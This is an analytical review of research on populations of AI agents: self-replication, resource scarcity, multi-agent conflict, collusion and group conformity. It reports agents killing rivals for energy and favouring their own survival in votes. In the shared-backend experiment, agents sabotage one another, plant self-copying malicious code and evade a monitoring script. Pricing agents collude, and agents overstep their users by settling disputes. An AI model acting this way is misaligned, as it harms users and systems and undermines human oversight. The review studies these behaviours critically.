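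*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, corrected part of this account. The 2024 experiments could detect copiers only once they had become common. Knierim and colleagues used a test that recognises individual copiers and found that the original system went through about 5 million programs before the first one appeared. Completely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to produce copiers, but copiers needed it to spread, since they become common only by overwriting other strings.

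Self-copying programs can arise by chance only if a very short program can copy itself. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and in an easier variant it was 25. No copier arose by chance in either version, even after billions of executions, although copiers that they inserted by hand often took over. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only about one random string in 10⁶⁰ would work. An AI agent is far too large to appear from random code, but a person or another agent can write a copying script on purpose.

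### When language models write the programs

Random changes usually break a program, but a language model can make changes that a programmer would consider sensible. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes early work in which using a language model this way made evolution much faster at designing simulated robots.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated memory and win by making their opponents crash. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote programs and repeatedly altered them in search of one that could beat the winners of earlier rounds. The new winner then joined the opponents for later rounds.

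A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of human-written programs on average. After up to 1,000 alterations aimed at a single opponent, a program typically beat or tied with 28% of them, and one from the runs with many rounds beat or tied with 85%. Across 96 separate runs, the winners became better against unfamiliar opponents and more alike in behaviour, but their code did not become more alike. The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only across many runs. Comparing only the code of separately developed agents could miss similar convergence.

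Programs that ran many threads at once did best, because an opponent had to stop them all. Omohundro gave much the same reason for expecting a chess robot to make copies of itself. When each new program had to compete against as many as ten earlier winners instead of just the latest one, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But earlier winners never changed in response to later ones, and the researchers decided what counted as winning, so the experiment was more like selective breeding than an ecosystem.

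Changes made by a language model may also be less varied than they look. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Random changes did not do this. The models had no information about how well the programs worked, so the result does not mean that they would keep repeating structures when solving a real problem. It does help explain why Kumar and colleagues got worse results when they stopped deliberately preserving different kinds of program.

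In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the language model itself reproduces. A tiny model outputs the text of a program, and running that program trains a new tiny model to output the same text. Mistakes in the output act as mutations. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the original programs, and five other leading models also wrote working programs when Hintze gave them a description of the task.

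Hintze deliberately began one experiment with a poor copier. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each of 100 models had a fixed amount of computation, so accurate copiers that used little of it left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies, largely because of two mutations. In an earlier experiment, Hintze had favoured models that used little computation to reproduce. One mutant saved computation by barely training its offspring. It filled 99 of the 100 places for parents, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

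Traits decayed when they made no difference to success. In one line of descent, the program carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly. In another line, Hintze selected for skill at a simple block-catching game, and a program reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

Hintze also let models pass on their weights directly, with small random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve survived because a two-character change disabled the line of code that caused mutations. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

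### What carries over to AI agents

Hintze concludes that large models are not about to evolve in this way. Exact copies of a model's weights have no variation, and training a successor on the parent's output is expensive and loses knowledge. Two days of training on a rented data-centre processor produced a successor to Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use, that kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing. This is good evidence about weights, but agents can also evolve through their prompts, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

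The speed of evolution in Tierra depends on random errors. If programs copy themselves at the ancestor's speed, a billion instructions allow more than a million copies, enough to replace the population about 3,000 times. If AI agents were replaced every hour, 3,000 replacements would take about four months. Deliberate changes could shorten this, but the Core War experiments needed hundreds of alterations to produce good programs, even with a language model making them. Design therefore probably reduces trial and error without eliminating it.

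Tierra's programs could not leave the simulated computer, and Ray designed it that way partly to keep them from becoming viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Agents with internet access have no such barrier, but people can change their rules when something goes wrong. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that, according to critics, systems like Tierra stop producing new forms because their environments are small and uniform. A network of real agents would be far more varied, so it might keep producing them.

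Parasitism seems likely to carry over to AI agents, because it can arise whenever one program does work that another can use without giving anything in return, even if the programs are large and don't change through random errors. Agents that can run each other's tools or borrow each other's credentials are in much the same position as programs in Tierra that could run each other's code. An owner can therefore limit parasitism by restricting those permissions, although capable agents may find routes the owner left open by mistake.

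A less obvious danger is that traits decay when nothing selects for them. Suppose agents write the instructions for their successors, and the owner keeps whichever agents finish the most work. As with Hintze's 100 facts, selection would then do nothing to preserve a rule against unauthorised copying, and it would work against the rule if obeying it slowed agents down. Rewriting by a language model preserves meaning better than random mutation does, so the rule might last much longer, but nobody has measured how long. The remedy is to test every new agent for the rule before letting it run, so that only agents that keep the rule survive.

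## Experiments in which agents compete for scarce resources

Unlike the programs in Tierra, which competed for memory and processor time, agents that run on language models can consider their situation before acting. Researchers have put groups of these agents into small simulated worlds, made a resource scarce and recorded how the agents behaved.

### Eating, reproducing and killing on a grid

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025) describes agents that reproduced without instructions on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami based this environment on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food.

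| Action | Effect on the agent's energy |
|---|---|
| Stay put | Costs 1 |
| Move one square | Costs 2 |
| Reproduce | Costs 150 |
| Step onto food | Gains 50 |
| Share | Gives a chosen amount to a nearby agent |
| Attack | Kills a nearby agent and takes its energy |

Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, all much less capable than today's: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. In their experiment, agents die if they run out of energy. They see only the squares around them, and can message neighbours and keep notes from their last three steps.

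The prompt gave agents no goal and no instruction to survive or reproduce. But it listed reproduction among the available actions and told agents that they could "attack and kill" others for their energy and would die without energy. At every step it also showed each agent its parent, descendants and any attackers, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings".

To test reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami supplied plenty of food, switched off sharing and attacking, and ran the simulation for 200 steps. The population grew exponentially and few agents died. Conditions were very easy, since three squares of food were enough to produce one offspring and nothing removed agents that kept eating. Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o-mini because an unrestricted population of larger models would have cost too much to run. The result is therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave, or how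 GPT-4o-mini would behave if food were scarce.

In a longer run with a limit of 60 agents, the agents could again share and attack. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

The harshest test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it first killed the other, so killing could only postpone starvation. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't show this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and the smaller Gemini model attacked as often as the larger one.

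In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always obeyed. When it led through lethal poison, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always obeyed. An agent could refuse without having a survival instinct. By Omohundro's argument, an agent that cared only about the treasure might also avoid the poison, because it couldn't fetch the treasure if it died.

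### Drive, story or menu

These results have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have a drive to survive and reproduce. They may be continuing a familiar kind of human story, in which starving characters fight and thriving ones have children. Or they may just be choosing from a short list of actions that includes reproducing and killing. Masumori and Ikegami favour a mixture of the first two, in which models absorb survival habits from human writing. A tendency learned from stories would still be a drive if it persisted when the story changed.

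Masumori and Ikegami changed the story slightly by adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The study's table shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking altogether, but the text describes the opposite. Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits the story explanation at least as well, because the added sentence changed nothing about energy or death. The evidence is also thin, because all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials and that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A gap that wide would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

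A better control would vary the words and the consequences separately. In one version, each agent would have a counter instead of energy, and an agent whose counter reached zero would get no more turns. An agent could also use 150 points to open a second counter, which another agent would run. In another version, the prompt would keep the words "die" and "kill" but explain that a dead agent carries on as before. An agent with a survival drive should protect itself only in the first version, while an agent that follows the story should protect itself only in the second.

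Masumori and Ikegami could have tested whether agents reproduce merely because reproduction is a listed option by adding a useless action that uses as much energy, such as painting a square for 150 units. If agents painted about as often as they reproduced, the exponential growth would be weak evidence of a drive to reproduce. They replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and saw similar behaviour, but they did not add a useless action for comparison.

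### Overload

Scarcity can also hurt a group whose members cannot attack each other. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), for example, each agent only decided in each round whether to try for a shared resource. The physicist Neil Johnson ran this game with seven agents and measured how often the system was overloaded, meaning that more agents tried than the resource could serve.

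*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) gives an example in which three agents want a resource that can serve only one. Each tries to use it with probability 1/3, so on average one agent tries per round. All three try with probability 1/27, and exactly two try with probability 6/27. The resource is therefore overloaded in 7/27 of rounds, or 26%, even though average demand equals capacity. If the three agents always made the same choice, the outcome would be worse, because all three would try in a third of rounds and none would try in the rest.

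Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Agents try independently, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population.
2. Agents use identical language models and learn from their results.
3. Agents use different models but do not learn.
4. Agents use different models and learn.
5. Agents also sense one another and form groups with others of similar disposition.

The models were tiny, such as GPT-2, and did not reason about the game. Each predicted the next demand figure from recent ones, and separate code turned that prediction into a probability of trying for the resource. Learning adjusted a single number, which set how strongly an agent followed its model's prediction or acted against it. Group formation at level 5 was also part of the code.

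When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. When it could serve more than half, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. Johnson attributes this to the groups the agents formed, typically two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. If one group tries for the resource while the other holds back, three or four agents want it, which is too many for a capacity of two but not for a capacity of four. When capacity was two, sensing others reduced overload by about 12 percentage points compared with level 4, because it broke up larger herds.

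However, the ratio of capacity to population would matter even if the agents had no sophistication. Level 1 agents received the right probability for each capacity, so they tried more often when there was more room. The table compares their overload rate with that of seven agents that each toss a fair coin regardless of capacity.

| Capacity | Level 1 agents | Coin tossers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
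| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin tossers also do worse than level 1 below half capacity and better above it. At a capacity of one, their overload rate of 94% is close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. Johnson notes that demand at level 5 stayed around three or four agents even when there was room for more. The low overload when capacity was abundant therefore came at least partly from agents leaving capacity idle, which this measure does not penalise.

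The finding that some individuals profit while the system fails calls for similar caution. At a capacity of one, level 5 agents that followed their model's predictions won 84% of rounds. But holding back during an overload also counts as a win, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. In at least nine in ten of those wins, then, the agent guessed correctly but got none of the resource.

Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical, cheap software in the cars. That would work only if somebody gave the software the ratio of stations to cars.

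Mori and Johnson repeated the game with commercial models. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, smaller models in 53.8%, and agents that decided by coin toss in 31.25%. They caution that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned. With three agents and a capacity of one, large models overloaded the system in 25% of rounds when the prompts made them all cautious and in 89% when the prompts made them all optimistic.

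*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows why similar agents crowd together. Nine agents each had one job and one last round to finish it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. All nine agents saw the same evidence that server A, which had been down, was working again. With GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent chose A, so about six jobs finished when eight could have.

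Greed doesn't explain this, because when all the others chose A, an agent had a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job there but was certain to finish it at B. Telling Haiku how many agents were competing made no difference.

Giving the agents different inputs helped. When each of the nine saw a different number, with no explanation of what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6.00 finished jobs to 7.25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine saw the same number, Sol finished only 5.12. Ezaki and colleagues used the same set of numbers in both cases and changed only how they distributed them, so this is strong evidence that the crowding comes from identical agents responding identically to identical information. Different numbers didn't help every model, since Haiku kept choosing server A. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left, because server A could take them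 all.

In the example cluster, eighty task finishers started from one template could therefore leave processors idle and jobs unfinished, even without any gatherers.

### Harvesting a resource that grows back

A crowded server can take just as many jobs the next day, but an overfished fishery may not recover. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether language-model agents can share a resource that overuse can deplete. *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises its rules. The agents share a pool of up to 100 units for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to the maximum of 100, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. If the agents together take 50 units from a full pool, it refills, so they can take 50 every round. If they take 80, the remaining 20 grow back to only 40.

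Most early models failed to sustain a shared resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained it for all 12 rounds, but those that failed typically took more than 70% of it in the first round and exhausted it within two rounds.

Newer models usually keep a shared pool from running out when all the agents have equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four copies of the same model a pool of 120 units that doubled after each harvest. In the equal version, all four chose at once and could take up to 30 units each. In the second version, one agent was a boss who chose last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, this agent was a king who could take everything left. In the fourth, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. The table gives the percentage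 of five runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
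| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The agents used the same model and earned their payoff in the same way but differed in power, so a population can collapse without any difference in drives. Taking three more units immediately gained an agent only 0.25 points, because it earned 1 point but lost 0.75 from its share of the value of what remained. The other three agents lost 2.25 points between them. Ignorance of the rules does not explain the collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 questions, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left. Borah turned off the usual randomness in the models' answers, and several models gave identical results in all five runs, so these rates are less certain than if the runs had been independent.

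Equal agents can still overdraw a shared resource if it grows back too slowly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared an energy reserve and were told to keep their own electricity running. They could not communicate or see what the others took. The reserve regrew logistically, so it replenished fastest when half full. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved it when demand did not exceed its maximum regrowth rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three overdrew it.

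At 20%, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the reserve's fastest regrowth, so on average they hardly economised. Once the reserve fell below half, it also regrew more slowly, which made the shortage worse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that more patient use could have sustained the reserve. The agents' instructions gave them a drive to keep themselves running, but the way they pursued it reduced their own later supply.

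### Deciding who has to go

Some shortages are too severe to solve through restraint alone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes five agents that share a fishery and each need 7 fish a round, or 35 in total. They can write laws as short programs and vote on them, including laws that remove members. The lake can supply 50 fish a round in the easiest version but only 28, enough for four agents, in the harshest.

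Rehm counted a run as successful if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had removed members. In the easiest version, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference could be due to chance because Rehm made many comparisons. With lawmaking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two GPT-5.4 models and two Qwen 3.5 models each succeeded in all five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in four, Mistral Small 4 in one and Mistral Large 3 in none. In the harshest version, only one of 40 runs succeeded, and it used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

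In the harshest version, starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%. The treasury should have been enough for any group that fished sustainably, since a shortfall of 7 units a round adds up to 84 over 12 rounds. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs with the treasury, but five of the other seven models never did.

Without a treasury, the agents often proposed laws to remove members but rarely passed them. Rehm tested one such law separately and changed only what voters saw. It won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent who would be removed and 55% when the removal would happen later, to an agent not yet named. Voters generally understood what the second version would do, and two thirds mentioned the removal when explaining their votes.

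The agents favoured themselves. In the harshest version without extended reasoning, agents that had written a removal law voted for it 66% of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 19% of the time when it named the law's author. But this preference was easy to change. In another test with a fixed law and a severe shortage, agents approved their own removal in 34% of votes. A short note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Each figure comes from 80 votes across eight models, so this is much better evidence than the six trials in the grid experiment.

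Rehm concludes that the models have almost no stable disposition to discover. That may go too far, since the agents' default preference for themselves appeared in seven of the eight models. But if one note can move the result from 2.5% to 91%, a test under one prompt can't establish how strongly an agent will try to survive under another. An operator can also accidentally give agents a drive to survive, or remove one.

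## Experiments that mix agents with different goals

Agents can clash even when nothing is scarce, if their instructions cannot all be carried out at once. People who run separate agents on shared systems can easily cause such a clash by accident, since each knows only their own agent's instructions.

### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model worked on the same backend (the part of a program that runs on a server), and each had instructions to rewrite it in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

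Conflict consistently escalated, whichever model the agents used. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted malicious code, some of it self-copying, that seemed to come from another agent. One agent planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would not target it.

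The models differed more in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end. In some others, all but one agent gave up. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

In some trials that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent had first won by force and only later restored the other agents' access. On a real system, the damage might already be done by then. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

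Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many then apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions, so the agents settled a question that their users might have wanted to decide.

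Nobody had told these agents to defend themselves or disable rivals. They did so to finish a task, much as Omohundro predicted. But only one language could win, and the agents had enough access to lock each other out, so the experiment shows how agents handle a conflict but doesn't measure how often conflicts arise. Telling the agents about each other at the start would show how much of the sabotage came from their mistaken belief that they were under attack.

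The agents attacked one another even though they were copies of the same model. Yet other researchers reported in April 2026 that language models sometimes act to preserve other models. If this tendency lasts, it is a drive directed at the group. The two findings are compatible, since a model might protect another that isn't in its way. The protective behaviour could also come from stories about loyalty in human writing.

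A drive to preserve others could help a population grow even if no agent wanted to copy itself, because fewer agents would disappear. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a modest fall in losses can sharply lower the critical population size.

### Sellers that stop competing

Agents with opposed goals may also cooperate at somebody else's expense. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand pricing game, where customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. Competition should push the price down almost to the wholesale cost, which was 10 for every seller.

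The agents started colluding almost immediately when they could message one another privately, and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Matching can keep prices high because it removes the reward for undercutting. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 30 customers, and each earns 50 per round. If one cuts its price to 14, it wins every customer and earns 120 that round, a gain of 70. But if the others then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit, it forgoes the 50 it would have earned in each later round, which outweighs the gain after two rounds.

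The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Identical prices alone are weaker evidence, because honest competitors with the same costs would also charge the same price. The way to tell the two apart is to measure how far above 10 the price stays.

Agents that run on the same model may coordinate especially easily without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a program the same name. A market whose agents run on different models might be harder to rig.

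### What agents prefer singly and what a group settles on

A group of agents can settle on a choice that none of its members would make alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025, published in PNAS in 2026). The game repeatedly pairs two random agents, and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if they pick the same word and lose points if they don't. Agents remember only their most recent encounters, and Quadir, who wrote the university's announcement of the study, notes that they never learn they are in a group.

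Flint and colleagues first measured which word in each of eleven pairs four models preferred with an empty memory. They then simulated groups of 24 agents, 1,000 times for each pair. Some groups amplified the preference that single agents had. Others developed a preference although their members started neutral, and some settled on the word that single agents disfavoured. With "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

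A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice shows only how it behaves without a history. Suppose a model picks word A 60% of the time when its memory is empty, but picks word B 60% of the time when it remembers equal numbers of each. The preference for A affects only each agent's first choice, while the preference for B can affect many later ones.

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% in the smallest of four group sizes to 100% in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also change which word a group favored. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups reversed this preference only if they had at least six members.

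Running a language model for every agent would have been too expensive in the largest groups, which had up to a million agents. Flint and colleagues instead recorded how each model responded to every possible memory and used these records to simulate the groups. The simulations closely matched direct runs. However, all agents in a group used the same model, and it made no difference to them which word the group adopted. Flint and colleagues suggest that collusion and deception may also depend on group size. This has not yet been shown, but it is a good reason to test both at several group sizes.

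Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks when a group's choice is just chance. In Tanaka's model, each agent has a probability of using each label. A random speaker draws a label from its probabilities, and a random listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. Suppose everyone is undecided between "Dog" and "Cat". The first speaker has to pick one and happens to say "Cat", which makes the listener more likely to say "Cat" too. Such accidents can build up until the whole group agrees on a label that nobody preferred. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene can become common through luck.

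If speakers have a slight shared bias of strength h towards label A, then the chance that A wins is approximately

$$P(\text{A wins}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of agents and m is the number of labels in each message. For example, let α be 0.2, m be 1 and h be 0.01, so that an undecided speaker says A 50.25% of the time. A group of 8 then settles on A about 60% of the time, a group of 100 about 99% of the time, and a group of 800 practically always. The change from luck to bias happens around a group size of α/(mh), here 20 agents.

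GPT-4o agents followed this pattern. In groups of 8, the winner varied from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". In further tests with neutral labels, Tanaka found that both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 took roughly four times as many interactions to agree when the group doubled, as the model predicts.

A small test can therefore miss a bias that decides the outcome in a large group. It takes around 100 runs to tell a 60% chance from a coin toss, so a laboratory that ran only ten trials with the group of 8 would probably conclude that the choice was random. But Tanaka's formula can't explain the reversals that Flint and colleagues found, because it assumes that the bias is fixed and that larger groups follow it more reliably. Tanaka leaves groups whose agents differ to future work.

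Larger groups do not always follow their members' bias more closely. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents using three models. As groups grew, the pull towards the current majority stayed about the same or became slightly stronger, while the models' own bias tended to weaken. Where this happens, the starting mix of opinions matters more, and a bad consensus is at least as likely to take hold in a large group as in a small one.

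Groups can also settle on the wrong answer when the right one depends on facts that only some members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. Each agent had different information, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

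### How many it takes to change a group

A few agents that never change their choice may be able to change everyone else's. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) tested this by letting a group agree on one of two words and then adding agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with one Llama model to 67% with an older one. The share was smaller when the group had first agreed on the weaker word.

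The share of harmful agents needed to make a system collapse can also depend on the size of the population. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated financial markets with 100 to 2,000 agents, in which the harmful agents spread misleading messages to push up the price of an asset. A market counted as collapsed if these messages spread widely while prices became badly distorted or trading dried up. With 100 agents, half of the markets collapsed when 4.7% of the agents (about 5) were harmful. With 2,000 agents, half collapsed at 2.2% (44 agents). A limit of 3% could therefore look safe in a test with 100 agents but be too high for 2,000.

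Doubling each agent's average number of connections lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist barely changed it. Limiting how far messages travel might therefore protect a market better than making its members more independent. But only a few of the agents ran on language models, and the rest followed fixed rules. Replacing the language models with rules gave a similar pattern, so the results depend mainly on the structure of the simulated market. They also depend on the type of manipulation. Promoters with a wide audience could cause a collapse when they made up 1% of agents or less. Agents that placed fake orders had to make up 10% to 15%, and agents that faked trades caused no collapse even at 12%.

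*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* varied the proportion of selfish and collective agents in groups of 4 to 256. Each agent followed a fixed program that a language model had written for it. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini groups did well when a large share of their agents were collective, but their total payoff collapsed when that share fell to around 40%. Many of the collective agents apparently contributed only as long as enough others did. The payoff of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite groups did not collapse, because even their selfish agents contributed fairly often.

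Adding more cooperative agents does not always help a group. In a second game, a group avoided a disaster if at least half its members contributed, and any further contributions were wasted. Groups did best when about half their agents had collective instructions.

Even one bad agent can do harm if others trust it. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have noticed contradictions between the reports, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

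Agents with no goal can help a group cooperate. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), researchers replaced some of the language-model agents on a grid with agents that acted at random. A score for how persistently agents cooperated rose from 0.58 with no random agents to 0.65 when 40% were random, then fell to 0.54 at 80%. The scores for 30% and 40% were too close to tell apart, so the exact peak is uncertain.

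The best mix can also depend on the environment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed populations that harvested a shared resource. In simulations with simple rules, altruists did best in a harsh environment, while the mixed population did better in a rich one. In simulations with language models, selfish agents running on smaller models often survived longer than altruistic ones, which sometimes harvested too little and starved.

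### When agents copy what works

The researchers fixed the shares of selfish and collective agents in these experiments. In another part of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, users copied the assistants of more successful users, so the shares could change. The table gives the average share of collective agents after about 2,000 rounds of copying, along with their total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

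| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Collective agents do well when they mostly meet other collective agents, which happens more often in small groups. If half of all agents are collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective, while a random group of 64 has almost no chance. The few small groups that succeed give other users a reason to copy them.

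The rules of the public goods game also favour selfishness in large groups. An agent that pays 1 into the pot gets 0.50 of it back in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the difference between group sizes therefore comes from the researchers' choice of payoffs. If each agent's return from its own contribution did not shrink as the group grew, selfish agents might gain less of an advantage.

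Agents can also change by learning from each other's output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that safety always declines in a society of agents that keeps improving itself without outside help.

1. In each round, the agents produce a limited sample of text, and every agent retrains on that sample alone.
2. Rare behaviour may be missing from the sample. If a kind of response makes up one in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.
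3. Training then does nothing to maintain that behaviour, so on average it becomes rarer still.
4. Some safe behaviour is rare, so the agents move away from the human standard.

Wang and colleagues assume the third step without proving it. The argument also applies only to rare behaviour. A response that makes up 1% of outputs would be missing from such a sample only about once in 23,000 rounds. But a refusal that an agent needs only in unusual emergencies could well disappear, much as Hintze's self-replicating models lost facts that did not affect selection.

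"Always" is too strong even for a society that meets all the conditions. Under the theorem that Wang and colleagues use, isolated agents cannot gain information about the human standard, but they can keep what they have. Wang and colleagues formally conclude only that isolated societies "typically" become less safe. Their measure of safety also penalises any loss of variety. Agents that came to answer every request with the same polite refusal would be harmless but would score as less safe.

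Wang and colleagues then ran two self-improving systems on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for 20 rounds. In one system, a questioner wrote problems and a solver learned from them. In the other, agents stored lessons from their conversations. The researchers attacked both systems with 50 harmful requests and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The first system's average rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The second system's safety declined more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster.

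These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. The first system, at 3.6, was already giving harmful answers before the decline. Wang and colleagues also did not compare their systems with one that received outside data, so they can't show that isolation was the cause. Further training, even on harmless material, can also weaken a model's safety training. Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for agents, but those agents were not isolated because people could write prompts.

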